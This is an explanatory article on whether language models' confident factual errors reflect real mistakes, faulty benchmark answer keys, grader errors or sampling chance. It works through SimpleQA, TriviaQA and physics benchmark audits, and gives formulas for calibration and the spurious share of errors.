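# Are confident factual errors by language models real? Testing answer-key mistakes and chance as explanations

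## What a confident error is, and how a benchmark can report one that did not happen

A language model writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and at each step it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. These probabilities, or the model's own statements, give some indication of how sure it is of an answer. To test which facts a model has learned in training, researchers use benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with a key listing the reference answers and any accepted variants. A benchmark counts an answer as a confident error if it marks the answer wrong and the model's measured confidence in it is above a stated threshold. Recent studies count hundreds of these errors. Some may not be the model's mistakes, because the answer key or the marking can be wrong, and others may be wrong answers that the model happened to give once by chance.

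One benchmark of real search queries includes the question "who played the mom on lost in space?", with June Lockhart as the accepted answer. Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, put the question to the instruction-tuned version of Gemma, Google's open model. It answered Molly Parker, with a probability of 0.89 on the first token. The paper lists this among its examples of confident hallucinations (a hallucination is a false statement from a model). But Lockhart played the mother, Maureen Robinson, in the 1965 television series, and Parker played her in the 2018 Netflix remake. The question doesn't specify which series it means, so Parker is also correct, and the benchmark wrongly counted the answer as an error.

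### Four causes of the same mark

The simplest reason for an answer to be marked wrong is that it is wrong. Simhi and colleagues also list a question asking who published *Harry Potter and the Prisoner of Azkaban*, with Scholastic Inc as the accepted answer. An instruction-tuned Mistral model answered J.K. Rowling, at a probability of 0.99. Rowling wrote the book but did not publish it, so correcting the key would not make the answer right. When the key is right and a model repeatedly gives a false answer across samples and equivalent prompts, the answer is a systematic error.

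The Lost in Space case is a key error, meaning that the reference answer is false, outdated or only one of several defensible answers. Another item on the same list asks for the measure of the number of different species in an area. The accepted answer is "biodiversity", and Gemma's answer, "species richness", was counted as a hallucination, although ecologists use that term for exactly this count.

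Even when the answer key is right, the matching rule or model that grades the responses can mark a correct response wrong or a wrong one correct. This is a grader error. *SimpleQA Verified* (Haas, Yona and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a question about who governed Assam for some months of 1949. The response named Sri Prakasa, as the key does, and added the dates of his whole term. The automatic grader was run ten times on that response and did not give it the same grade each time. Key errors and grader errors together make up label noise.

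The last cause is chance. Models usually pick each token at random in proportion to its probability, and raising a setting called temperature makes unlikely tokens more likely to be picked. A model that answers a question correctly nine times in ten will sometimes get it wrong when a benchmark includes it only once. This variation in the answers to one question is sampling noise. It differs from question-sampling error, which is the uncertainty in a total score that comes from testing on a finite set of questions. Question-sampling error cannot make any single answer wrong.

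Many studies remove randomness by always taking the most probable token, which is called greedy decoding, but the wording of the prompt is still an arbitrary choice. Simhi and colleagues kept only questions that a model had answered in line with the key under a plain prompt, once with greedy decoding and five times with sampling. They then asked again after a preamble in which a child begs for help with a school project. Gemma had therefore answered June Lockhart under the plain prompt before it answered Molly Parker after the preamble. Both answers were correct, but the researchers recorded the second as a hallucination despite knowledge.

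### How factual benchmarks are built and marked

The benchmarks discussed here are closed-book. *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack Into the Parameters* (2020) uses "closed-book question answering" for a test in which the model receives only the question, with no article to read or database to search. Its answer must come from its parameters, the numbers set during training. Most of the evidence comes from four question sets.

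- **TriviaQA.** Joshi, Choi and colleagues (2017), in *TriviaQA*, gathered about 95,000 questions and answers from 14 trivia and quiz-league websites. They attached documents to each question, as a test of reading, and closed-book studies leave the documents out. Where the answer is the title of a Wikipedia article, as it is in more than nine cases out of ten, the key also accepts Wikipedia's aliases for it. A number or a free phrase has only the form that the quiz gave.
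- **Natural Questions.** Redfield, Epstein and colleagues (2019), in *Natural Questions*, started from anonymised queries to Google. An annotator saw the query beside one Wikipedia page from the top five search results and marked a short answer if the page had one. *Natural Questions* has five annotations for each development and test question, but only one for each of its 307,373 training questions. An annotator with the page on the 1965 series open would find June Lockhart there and have no reason to add Molly Parker.
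- **PopQA.** *When Not to Trust Language Models* (2022) introduced this set of about 14,000 questions, many of them about obscure people and things. Its makers drew facts of 16 relation types (who directed a film, what someone's occupation is) from Wikidata, a structured database, and put them into question templates. The key accepts every answer that Wikidata lists, so a true answer missing from Wikidata counts as false.
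- **SimpleQA.** Wei, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*, had paid annotators write 4,326 questions, each meant to have a single, undisputed answer that does not change over time. A second annotator answered every question independently, and only questions on which the two agreed stayed in.

Wei and colleagues also wanted SimpleQA's questions to be hard. Each question's writer looked at four responses from OpenAI models and could proceed only if at least one was incorrect. This filter selects hard questions, but it also lets wrong keys through more easily than right ones, because a correct response looks incorrect when the key is wrong. The second annotator's answer was meant to catch wrong keys, but Wei and colleagues put the remaining error rate at about 3 per cent. Newer sets still favour hard questions but have stricter standards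 for their keys. Haas and colleagues reduced SimpleQA to 1,000 questions, favouring those that three leading models had all missed, and checked the keys against further sources. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) describes a closed-book set that also keeps only questions that challenge models. Wikipedia must support every answer, and each fact must be static or have a date in the question.

Benchmarks mark responses in one of two ways. PopQA uses a string rule, which counts a response as correct if any part of it exactly matches an accepted answer. SimpleQA gives the response and the key to a second language model, which returns "correct", "incorrect" or "not attempted". The two methods can mark the same response differently. Wei and colleagues use the example of a question asking which Dutch player scored in open play against Argentina at the 2022 World Cup, where the key is Wout Weghorst. The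 response "Virgil van Dijk and Wout Weghorst" is incorrect under SimpleQA's rules because half of it contradicts the key. PopQA's rule would mark it correct because it contains the accepted name. String rules also mark a correct answer as incorrect when it takes a form that is not in the key.

### What "confident" means in numbers

Write $x$ for the prompt with its question, $y_1, \dots, y_T$ for the tokens of the answer, and $p_t$ for the probability that the model gives to $y_t$ after the prompt and the tokens before it. The shortest measure is the first-token probability:

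$$c_{\text{first}} = p_1$$

Simhi and colleagues skip filler such as "The answer is", so that $p_1$ is the probability of the answer's first token. They ignore later tokens because these tend to be nearly certain whether or not the answer is right. After "Molly", for example, "Parker" is very likely to follow. They also use a variant, the probability difference, which is the gap between the probabilities of the two most likely first tokens.

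The geometric mean token probability takes in the whole answer:

$$\bar{p} = \left(\prod_{t=1}^{T} p_t\right)^{1/T} = \exp\left(\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\ln p_t\right)$$

*The Alignment Paradox* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a study of how later stages of training affect confident errors, counts an answer as confident when $\bar{p}$ is at least 0.95. The root in the formula puts short and long answers on one scale, but it also means that $\bar{p}$ is no longer the probability of the answer. That probability is the plain product, which equals $\bar{p}^{\,T}$. The reference answers in their question set average 4.5 tokens, and $0.95^{4.5} \approx 0.79$. So for an answer of that length at the threshold, there is about a one in five chance that a random draw from the model would produce a different string, which could be another answer or the same answer in other words. Huang and colleagues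 calculate that for an 11-token answer, the probability at the threshold falls to 0.57. A 4.5-token answer would need a geometric mean of about 0.989 for its full probability to reach 0.95.

A long answer can also count as confident when the model was unsure of its first token. If the last four tokens of a five-token answer are certain, the answer passes the 0.95 threshold with a first-token probability of only 0.77. Uncertainty about the first token matters most because that is where "Lockhart" and "Parker" differ. Simhi and colleagues set their thresholds in yet another way, at the value that best separates a model's right answers from its wrong ones. For one Mistral model that value was 0.5, and their printed examples of high certainty include "species richness" at 0.31. Counts of confident errors from the two studies therefore can't be compared without conversion.

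Other measures need several answers to the same question. Semantic entropy shows how widely a model's sampled answers spread over different meanings. A second model sorts the samples into $C$ clusters of like meaning, so that "NYC" and "New York City" land together, and the calculation in Simhi and colleagues is

$$SE \approx -\frac{1}{C}\sum_{i=1}^{C}\ln p(c_i \mid x)$$

where $p(c_i \mid x)$ is the probability of cluster $i$. Here low values mean confidence, and a model whose samples all share one meaning scores zero. The formula gives every cluster the same weight, whereas entropy in the textbook sense weights each term by its probability. For two meanings at 0.9 and 0.1 the formula yields 1.20 and textbook entropy 0.33, so thresholds on this scale do not travel well either.

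Self-consistency is the share of repeated answers to one question that agree with the most common answer. If answer $a$ turns up $n_a$ times in $N$ attempts,

$$SC = \frac{\max_a n_a}{N}$$

Wei and colleagues asked each question 100 times at temperature 1 and grouped the answers by matching strings. Simhi and colleagues use a similar-sounding but different measure, "sampling", which is one minus the ratio of distinct outputs to samples. If ten answers split evenly between two names, their self-consistency is 0.5, but their "sampling" score is 0.8.

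Stated confidence is measured by asking the model for its best guess and a percentage, then dividing the percentage by 100. An ordinary user can read this percentage from a single answer without seeing the model's token probabilities. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, warn that the different signals are not interchangeable, since a model can have trustworthy token probabilities and untrustworthy statements about itself, or the reverse.

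What makes any of these numbers trustworthy is calibration. A model is calibrated if, among the answers it gives with confidence $p$, a fraction $p$ are correct. The usual summary is expected calibration error, which sorts $N$ answers into $M$ bins by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m)-\text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

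$B_m$ is the set of answers in bin $m$, and acc and conf are its accuracy and mean confidence. Suppose that 60 of 100 answers have a mean confidence of 0.97 and the benchmark marks 48 of them right, while the other 40 have a mean confidence of 0.55 and it marks 20 right. The calibration error is then $0.6 \times 0.17 + 0.4 \times 0.05 = 0.122$. If three of the twelve wrong marks in the upper bin are due to errors in the answer key, the true accuracy there is 0.85 and the calibration error drops to 0.092, so key errors caused about a quarter of the apparent miscalibration. The value also depends on how the analyst draws the bins, and a model can bring it close to zero by always reporting its average accuracy as its confidence, even though this doesn't show which answers are more likely to be wrong.

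### Which test can exclude which explanation

Asking a model the same question repeatedly helps test whether a wrong answer was due to chance. A wrong answer with a probability of one half on each independent draw would appear in all ten of ten draws only about once in a thousand tries, so one that does is very unlikely to be sampling noise. Rewording the question similarly tests whether the error depends on a particular phrasing.

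Neither procedure checks whether the answer key is correct. If the key is false and a model gives the true answer with probability 0.99, it will give the same "error" ten times in a row in about 90 per cent of trials. Perfect consistency is equally expected whether the model is systematically wrong or the model is right and the key is wrong, so it cannot be used to distinguish the two. Greater confidence does not help, since a model may well be surest where it is right.

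Only a check against outside sources can test whether the answer key is right, and those sources must be independent of the ones used to write the key. Wikipedia is among the sources for about 3,500 of SimpleQA's 4,326 questions, so an auditor who looks up an answer there may find the same mistake that is in the key. Wei and colleagues mention that Wikipedia and the History Channel's website give different dates for Richard Nixon's retirement from the Naval Reserve. An outside check can show that an answer is false, but it may not show whether the model would give that answer again. Calling an error systematic therefore requires both repeated asking and an outside check on the same questions.

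To find grader errors, someone has to read the raw response beside the key. Running the grader again can catch some of them. Haas and colleagues graded each response ten times at a high temperature and reviewed by hand those with the most disagreement, which is how they found the Assam case. This procedure would miss a response that the grader misreads the same way all ten times, for the same reason that repeated sampling misses a wrong key.

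### Why it matters for abstention and error detection

Many proposed safeguards rely on confidence. In selective prediction, a system answers when its confidence exceeds a threshold and otherwise declines or passes the question to a person. This catches low-confidence errors but misses confident ones. If sampling noise produced a confident error, a simple fix is to ask the model several times and take the majority answer. If the error is systematic, the false answer wins the vote, so the designer has to look the fact up elsewhere or change the training. If the answer key is wrong, the model needs no fix, and training it to match the key would teach it a falsehood.

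Label noise also distorts evaluations of safeguards such as error detectors. A common measure of an error detector is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen incorrect one; guessing gives 0.5. Every confident, correct answer marked incorrect by mistake lowers the AUROC and makes the detector look worse than it is.

Scoring rules that penalise wrong answers magnify the effect of answer-key mistakes. Wei and colleagues discuss a rule that gives one point for a correct answer, nothing for declining and a penalty of $k$ points for an incorrect answer. Answering has a higher expected score than declining when the chance $c$ of being right satisfies $c - k(1-c) > 0$, or $c > k/(k+1)$. With a penalty of 9, the chance must exceed 90 per cent. Under that penalty, a model that answered all 100 questions correctly would score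 $97 - 27 = 70$ if the answer key were wrong on three of them. If it had declined those three questions, it would have scored 97.

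## The case that faulty answer keys and grading explain the errors

On this view, many confident errors are correct answers that a bad key or a careless grader marked wrong. This can be true even if most answer keys are correct. If a model is nearly always right when it is confident, a small number of wrong keys can produce as many wrong marks as the model's real mistakes do. The case depends on how often keys and graders are wrong and how often a confident model is right.

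### SimpleQA's own estimate of its defects

OpenAI's *Introducing SimpleQA* (2024) reported the 3 per cent error rate for SimpleQA when the benchmark was released. The developers had a third annotator answer a random sample of 1,000 questions on which the first two annotators had agreed. The third annotator's answer differed on 5.6 per cent. After reading through the disagreements, the developers attributed half of them to mistakes in the check itself, where the third annotator had misread a source or answered incompletely, or the grader had rejected a good answer. The other half, 2.8 per cent of the sample, were real defects, such as ambiguous questions and websites that contradicted each other.

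This method finds a defect only where the third annotator disagreed, so it misses any mistake that all three annotators shared.

In 2024, models failed far more than the 3 per cent of questions that were defective. GPT-4o, then a leading OpenAI model, got fewer than 40 per cent of SimpleQA right. Even if it had lost a mark on every defective question, defects would explain at most about one in twenty of its failures across all levels of confidence combined. But they can explain a much larger share of the failures among confident answers alone.

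### What SimpleQA Verified removed

Most of the cuts that reduced SimpleQA from 4,326 questions to 1,000 were unrelated to wrong answer keys. Haas and colleagues dropped questions that shared a source, near-duplicates (119 questions asked about the founding of Colombian municipalities), questions whose source websites restrict AI companies' crawlers, and questions on over-represented topics. They then checked the answers to the remaining 1,218 questions.

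They used several models with web search, along with the original reference pages, to look for conflicting sources. For non-numeric answers, they removed questions that were clearly ambiguous or had sources pointing to different answers, and they corrected the key where they could. For numeric answers, they used an automatic grader that could run code to check whether the sources fell within 5 per cent of the key, and dropped questions that failed. The next step changed the marking of numeric answers but removed no questions. The table gives the F1 score of Gemini 2.5 Pro, Google's leading model at the time, after each step. F1 is the harmonic mean of the share of all questions answered correctly and the share of attempted questions answered correctly.

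| Step | Questions left | Gemini 2.5 Pro, F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Before the answers were checked | 1,218 | 54.0 |
| Conflicting sources resolved, non-numeric answers | 1,117 | 56.1 |
| Conflicting sources resolved, numeric answers | 1,073 | 56.5 |
| Acceptable ranges added to numeric answers | 1,073 | 58.4 |
| Questions that all the leading models solved removed | 1,000 | 55.6 |

The two source checks removed 145 questions, or 12 per cent, which is about four times OpenAI's estimate of the defect rate. Part of the gap arises because the selection favoured questions that leading models had missed, which are more likely to have wrong keys. A conflict between sources also doesn't prove the key is wrong. But the 12 per cent leaves out questions whose keys the researchers corrected and kept.

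Gemini was marked wrong more often on the removed questions than on the benchmark as a whole. It attempts almost every question, so its F1 scores are close to its accuracy and correspond to about 658 correct answers before the first check and 627 after it. If the removals alone explain the change, Gemini had been marked right on only about 31 of the 101 removed questions, compared with 54 per cent overall.

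Accepting a range of values for some numeric answers raised the score by 1.9 points, or about 20 questions. The original grading instructions required a number to match the key to the last significant figure. Haas and colleagues sorted 201 numeric answers by type and kept exact matching for 89, mostly small counts. They allowed about 1 per cent either way for 84 others and about 5 per cent for 12 very large quantities. The remaining 16 were codes or faulty data. One question asks how many UN Volunteers served in 2019, and the key is 8,282. The old grader rejected a response of 8,333, but the new one accepts it because the range runs from 8,199 to 8,365.

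Some of these changes relax the standard rather than fix a mistake. Another question asks for the exact number of visitors to Edinburgh Castle in 2018. The correct answer in the key is 2,111,578. A model answered 2,111,532, called it the exact figure and attributed it to official statistics. The new rule marks this answer correct, although it is off by 46.

After all the checks, Gemini still missed more than 40 per cent of the questions. Faulty answer keys and strict grading of numerical answers had lowered its score by a few points, but they did not account for most of the answers marked wrong. The benchmark doesn't record confidence, so these scores can't show how many of the remaining wrong answers were confident.

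### Correct answers that graders reject

When Haas and colleagues graded each response ten times, the grades varied for four kinds of response. Grades for correctness varied when a response added extra information to a right answer, as in the Assam case, or gave an approximate number. For example, the answer key says that the astronomer Annie Jump Cannon could classify 200 stars an hour by 1913, and a response that gave three a minute, or 180 an hour, received conflicting grades. When a response hedged or claimed that the information didn't exist, the grades varied on whether the model had attempted an answer at all. Hedged answers are unlikely to become confident errors, so the first two kinds matter more here.

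TriviaQA has similar problems. *ECUAS$_n$* (2026), a paper on how to score systems that report their own uncertainty, describes the usual practice of grading TriviaQA with a language model as fragile and often faulty. Its tests use 455 questions that people had reviewed. For 199 of them, at least one system's response did not contain an accepted answer word for word, so a person had to mark the responses.

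Graders reject good answers much more often on some question sets than on others. *What Does Your Short-Answer VQA Score Actually Measure?* (2026) examines questions about images. These test perception and reading more than recall, but their answer keys are similarly short. On the ST-VQA set, a language model reread the answers that the official scoring had marked wrong and judged 28 to 48 per cent of them acceptable, depending on which system had answered. On ChartQA-Machine, which asks about charts, the figure was 0 to 4 per cent.

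Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026), in *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, traced one bias in grading to which of two rules the grader applies. Under reference faithfulness, an answer is a hallucination if it contains any claim that the key doesn't support. Under factual correctness, it is a hallucination only if it contradicts the key or contains a specific claim that is false. The rules give different results when a correct answer adds a true claim that isn't in the key. When asked which city the River Yarra flows through, a model answered Melbourne and added that Melbourne is the capital of Victoria. The key was just "Melbourne", so a grader following the faithfulness rule called the answer a hallucination.

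The researchers collected three small open models' answers to 300 questions, about a third of them from TriviaQA, and a person labelled each of the 900 answers for factual correctness. Seven language models then graded the same answers. Under an instruction to check faithfulness, GPT-5-mini wrongly flagged 70 of Llama-3-8B's 300 answers and missed 3 hallucinations. When the instruction asked for factual correctness, it wrongly flagged 15 and missed 21. Under the faithfulness instruction, GPT-5.4 wrongly flagged 144 of Mistral-7B's answers and missed no hallucinations.

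Automatic grading can also undercount errors. ROUGE-L, which several studies of hallucination detectors rely on, measures how much an answer's wording overlaps with the key. With a cut-off chosen on separate data, it missed 68 of Llama-3-8B's hallucinations and raised 25 false alarms. A study's error count can therefore be too high or too low, depending on how the answers are labeled.

To test whether added material caused the false alarms, Valjakka and colleagues took 140 answers that two people had judged free of hallucination. A language model reduced each one to its core answer only by deleting words. Human checkers rejected two shortened versions, which left 138 pairs. The average length fell from 48 words to 16. GPT-5-mini, again under the faithfulness instruction, flagged 73 of the full answers (52.9 per cent) but only 32 of the shortened ones (23.2 per cent). Forty-five answers went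 from flagged to cleared, and four went the other way. Each pair gave the same core answer, so this is good evidence that the additions caused many of the false alarms. They were not the only cause, since GPT-5-mini still flagged nearly a quarter of the correct core answers.

This bias matters most in studies that grade whole paragraphs from verbose models, and less where models answer in a few words or the grader has instructions to ignore additions, as in SimpleQA Verified.

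### An expert re-grading of physics benchmarks

Physics provides the most extreme example of scores that reflect faulty benchmarks. In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) had faculty members and graduate researchers review answers from OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol that the original graders had rejected. The reviewers examined 152 rejected answers on three benchmarks drawn from public exercises and exams, and attributed 57 to a wrong key or a defective question, 91 to the grader and 4 to the model. Faulty keys, questions and grading therefore accounted for 97 per cent of the apparent errors.

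Many of the grader errors were simple. One problem was to find the tension in a rope around three balls of weight $P$. The answer key had $\frac{\sqrt{6}}{18}P$ and the model answered $\frac{P}{3\sqrt{6}}$. These are equal, but the automatic rule compared how the expressions were written and gave no credit.

The experts also reviewed 98 rejected answers from the physics part of Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of difficult questions written by specialists. They attributed 86 of the rejections to the key or the question, 4 to the grader and 8 to the model. One of these questions asks for the value of $(1-\cos\theta_{14})/(1-\cos\theta_{34})$, where each $\theta$ is the angle between two stars. The key was $-\sqrt{2}$, which is impossible because neither the numerator nor the denominator can be negative. The model's answer, $2-\sqrt{2}$, was correct.

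Even repeated failures were not always the model's fault. On PHYBench, one of the three public sets, the grader rejected all five of the model's attempts at 56 questions. The experts attributed only three of these 56 failures to the model.

The 97 per cent figure can't be applied to TriviaQA or SimpleQA, because it comes from physics problems, which don't test factual recall. An expert can prove that a physics answer key is wrong by deriving the answer, but checking a birth date requires a reliable record. A formula can also be written in many equivalent forms, so a rule-based grader has more chances to reject a correct formula than a correct name. The experts also reviewed only rejected answers on these sets, so they could not have found wrong answers that were marked correct.

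### Why label noise concentrates among confident errors

Consider all the confident answers that a model gives on a benchmark. Let $c$ be the fraction that are truly correct and $e$ the fraction of keys that are wrong. When a correct answer meets a wrong key, the benchmark marks it wrong, which happens to a fraction $ce$ of the confident answers. The benchmark also marks the truly incorrect answers wrong, and these are a fraction $1-c$. The spurious share of the confident errors is therefore

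$$S = \frac{ce}{1-c+ce}$$

For a given rate of faulty answer keys, the more accurate a model is, the larger the share of its recorded errors that are spurious. Suppose a model gives 1,000 confident answers and 3 per cent of the keys are wrong. If 990 answers are correct, about 30 of them are marked wrong because of faulty keys. The model also makes 10 real errors, so about 75 per cent of the recorded errors are spurious. If 900 answers are correct, there are 27 spurious errors and 100 real ones, and the spurious share falls to 21 per cent. If 600 are correct, there are 18 spurious errors and 400 real ones, a share of 4 per cent.

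The number of spurious errors changes much less than the number of real ones. At low confidence, the model makes so many mistakes of its own that the wrong keys hardly matter. At high confidence it makes few, and the same rate of wrong keys can produce most of the errors. The share also depends heavily on $e$:

| Confident answers truly correct ($c$) | 1% of keys wrong | 3% of keys wrong | 10% of keys wrong |
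|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 1% | 4% | 13% |
| 0.90 | 8% | 21% | 47% |
| 0.97 | 24% | 49% | 76% |
| 0.99 | 50% | 75% | 91% |

The formula makes several assumptions:

- **Wrong keys are equally common whether or not the model is right or confident.** This fails if the questions a model is sure about concern famous facts, whose keys are probably more reliable. It fails in the other direction if the benchmark's makers selected questions that models had missed.
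- **A correct answer never matches a wrong key.** If the key is only one of several defensible answers, the model may happen to give that one and lose nothing.
- **An incorrect answer never matches a wrong key.** But a model may have learned the same false date from the same web page that the annotator used. The benchmark then marks a false answer right, and the wrong key hides a real error instead of creating a spurious one.
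- **The grader makes no mistakes.** If it also rejects some correct answers, $e$ has to include these, which raises the spurious share.

Some evidence suggests that the concentration occurs in practice. *Are LLMs Better than Reported?* (2024) compared crowd workers' ratings of summaries with ratings by experts and by language models. Where the models disagreed with the crowd workers, the models were more often right when they were more confident. Rating summaries isn't recall, but the pattern is consistent with the formula. *Evaluating Persistent Calibration under Evolving Model Knowledge* (2026) describes a small check on TriviaQA. One of the researchers looked up the answers to 50 questions, half of which a model had apparently failed. Three had wrong keys, and all three were among the apparent failures. Three cases are too few for a reliable rate, and the check did not single out confident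 answers.

By the same reasoning, wrong keys can explain errors in at most a fraction $e$ of the confident answers. If a benchmark marks 15 per cent of a model's confident answers wrong, and 3 per cent of the keys for the confident answers are wrong, at least 12 of the 15 percentage points must have another cause.

The model's confidence isn't a reliable estimate of $c$ either. OpenAI found that the models it tested on SimpleQA consistently overstated their confidence. If a model claims to be 95 per cent sure but is right only 60 per cent of the time, and 3 per cent of the keys are wrong, those keys explain about 4 per cent of its confident errors. The objection is therefore much stronger against a model whose confidence is usually justified than against a badly overconfident one.

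### Why the objection grows stronger as models improve

When a better model is tested on the same benchmark, $c$ is higher but the same wrong keys remain. If 3 per cent of keys are wrong, spurious errors outnumber real ones once $c$ passes about 0.971. As $c$ rises from 0.90 to 0.99, real confident errors fall from 100 to 10 per thousand answers, while spurious ones rise from 27 to about 30.

Efforts to keep benchmarks difficult can increase the share of questions with wrong answer keys. Suppose that the makers of a new test start with a pool in which 3 per cent of keys are wrong, and keep only the questions that a model with a true accuracy of 95 per cent appears to miss. For every thousand questions in the pool, they will keep 50 that the model really got wrong and about 28 where its correct answer was marked wrong. On the formula's assumptions, about 38 per cent of the questions they keep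 will have wrong keys. The makers can avoid this only by checking the keys again after the selection.

Wrong keys also spread from older benchmarks to newer ones. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) found that mistakes in the mathematics set GSM8K and the multiple-choice set MMLU-Pro had passed unchanged into later benchmarks, sometimes in many variants. Strong models may then agree with each other and disagree with the key. This happened on 94 medical questions in *From Small to Large* (2026), and a model-based audit found fault with 59 of them. A benchmark-wide error rate is a poor guide to how often the key is wrong in such cases, and estimating that directly requires auditing the confident errors themselves.

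### Real failures that noisy keys had hidden

Correcting answer keys can also strengthen the evidence that a model's errors are real. In *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025) revised parts of fifteen older benchmarks on which models already scored well. Developers had largely stopped using such tests because they believed the last few per cent of errors came from bad labels. The researchers gave each question to several models and inspected every question that at least one model missed. They corrected wrong keys, removed defective questions and called the results "platinum" benchmarks.

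Defects in the answer key or the question caused more than half of the apparent errors on eight of the fourteen text benchmarks. On SVAMP, a set of simple arithmetic problems, the average number of errors per model fell from 18.8 to 4.3 after cleaning. On GSM8K it fell from 10.1 to 5.2, so about half of those errors had been real. On the Winograd set, which tests what a pronoun refers to, the average fell only from 16.6 to 15.0. In one Winograd question, someone stirs coffee with a pen and finds that "it got full of ink". Most of the models tested in early 2025 said that "it" was the pen rather than the coffee.

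With the bad questions gone, Vendrow and colleagues could look for patterns in the remaining mistakes. In one problem, a school with 67 classrooms of 66 students needs exactly 737 buses with 6 seats each. Claude 3.5 Sonnet calculated 737 but then rounded up to 738, with the explanation that a school can't hire a fraction of a bus. When the researchers generated similar problems, the model made the same mistake 20 per cent of the time when the right answer was prime. The right answers follow from simple arithmetic, so a bad key can't explain the result.

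Those tests involve reasoning and reading more than recall, and the models are now old. But Ansari and colleagues found real failures in a much newer model, GPT-5.6-Sol, even after they corrected the physics sets. On 45 questions in the corrected sets, the model gave fewer than two accepted answers in four attempts. One task was to add the symmetry factors of three diagrams. In all four attempts, the model correctly found the factors, 48, 16 and 128, but then added their reciprocals.

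## The case that chance explains the errors

GPT-5.6-Sol made its mistake with the symmetry factors in all four attempts, which would be unlikely by chance. But most benchmark scores come from one attempt at each question, and a model may rarely repeat the wrong answer it gave on that attempt. If many recorded errors are flukes, a list of them mostly reflects what happened in one run rather than what the model has learned.

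### Three sources of chance

Three things could have come out differently in that run. One is the random choice of tokens, which produces sampling noise.

The choice of prompt is another source of chance. Researchers who build a benchmark choose one wording for each question, one instruction and perhaps a few example questions with answers, although other versions would have worked as well. The model may answer any one prompt the same way every time, so this chance comes from the researchers' choice rather than the model's sampling.

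The last source of chance is the choice of questions. A benchmark's questions are a sample of all the questions of that kind its makers could have asked, and a different sample would have produced a somewhat different score. This question-sampling error affects total scores and comparisons between models, but not single answers.

*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) treats questions, prompt variants and repeated runs as separate sources of random variation. Averaging over more of one source reduces only the variation from that source. For example, a thousand answers to the same prompt give a precise estimate of how the model responds to that prompt, but they don't show how it responds when the prompt is reworded.

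### Splitting the noise in a score

Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, separates the noise from repeated answers from the noise due to the choice of questions. Let $A(x,\epsilon)$ be the mark, 1 or 0, that a model gets on question $x$ with random seed $\epsilon$. The law of total variance gives

$$\text{Var}_{x,\epsilon}[A] = \text{Var}_x\big[\text{E}_\epsilon[A]\big] + \text{E}_x\big[\text{Var}_\epsilon[A]\big]$$

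The first term on the right is the data variance, which measures how much the model's chance of success differs between questions. It causes question-sampling error. The second term is the prediction variance, which measures how much the mark on a fixed question varies between attempts. If only the tokens vary between attempts, this is sampling noise. Wang also counts the effects of prompt formatting as prediction noise.

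If $p_i$ is the probability of a right answer to question $i$ and $\bar{p}$ is the average over $N$ questions, the equation becomes

$$\bar{p}(1-\bar{p}) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i (p_i-\bar{p})^2 + \frac{1}{N}\sum_i p_i(1-p_i)$$

One run of a benchmark can't distinguish errors made by chance from errors a model always makes. For example, two models might both average 80 per cent. The first has a 0.8 probability of answering any question correctly, so its errors fall on different questions in every run. The second always answers the same 80 per cent of questions correctly and always fails the rest, so its errors never change. Both have a variance of 0.16, but it is all prediction variance in the first model and all data variance in the second.

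Repeating the run would reveal prediction noise but not data noise. In an example from Wang, model A gets 50 of 100 true-or-false questions right and model B gets 52, and neither ever changes an answer. A second run would reproduce both scores. But the number of right answers on a new set of 100 such questions has a standard deviation of about 5, so a lead of two questions doesn't show that B is better.

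Researchers can reduce this problem by comparing two models question by question. For models $A$ and $B$ on the same questions,

$$\text{Var}[A-B] = \text{Var}[A] + \text{Var}[B] - 2\,\text{Cov}[A,B]$$

Models of similar ability tend to fail on the same questions, which makes the covariance between their scores positive and the difference less noisy. Wang gives the example of HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems. For two models scoring near 50 per cent, the gap must be about 11 points to reach the usual 5 per cent significance level in an unpaired test. Pairing lowers that to about 8 points, and also averaging over repeated attempts lowers it to between 2 and 4.

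Wang usually found more prediction noise than data noise in paired comparisons at ordinary temperatures of 0.7 to 1, which is why averaging helps this much. This supports the view that the result of a single run depends a lot on luck. Most of the worked examples come from mathematics and programming, though, where a long solution can go wrong at many points. Short factual answers may vary less, and Wang did not separate confident answers from the rest.

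### Errors picked from a single run

Even when a total score is accurate, the individual errors behind it can be a poor sample of the model's usual behaviour. Let $q_i$ be the probability that the model answers question $i$ wrongly. A run produces $\sum_i q_i$ errors on average, and $\sum_i q_i^2$ questions go wrong in two independent runs. The share of errors from one run that would also be errors in the next is therefore

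$$R = \frac{\sum_i q_i^2}{\sum_i q_i}$$

Suppose a model fails each of 100 hard questions with probability 0.95 and each of 900 easy questions with probability 0.1. A single run yields about 95 errors on the hard questions and 90 on the easy ones. On a second run, the model repeats about 90 of the hard errors but only 9 of the easy ones, so only 54 per cent of the original errors recur. The total is still about 185 because new chance errors replace the old ones, and a researcher who looked only at the totals would see no sign of instability.

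The share of errors that don't recur, $1-R$, equals the prediction variance divided by the error rate. For the two imaginary models with 80 per cent accuracy, this share is 80 per cent for the model whose answers vary and zero for the one whose answers never change.

A confidence threshold removes many of these flukes. If confidence meant the probability of the whole answer, an error above a threshold of 0.95 would recur in at least 95 per cent of repeats. But the measures in use are looser. For a typical answer in Huang and colleagues' question set, a geometric mean of 0.95 per token gives a full probability of about 0.79, and Simhi and colleagues set the threshold for one model at 0.5. A model's stated confidence may also not match how often it gives the answer. Chance is therefore a more plausible explanation for errors that count as confident by stated confidence or a low threshold.

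Researchers often check for flukes by asking a question ten times. If an answer has probability $P$ on each independent draw, the chance of ten identical answers is $P^{10}$:

| Probability of the answer on one draw | Chance of ten identical answers |
|---|---|
| 0.70 | 3% |
| 0.79 | 9% |
| 0.95 | 60% |

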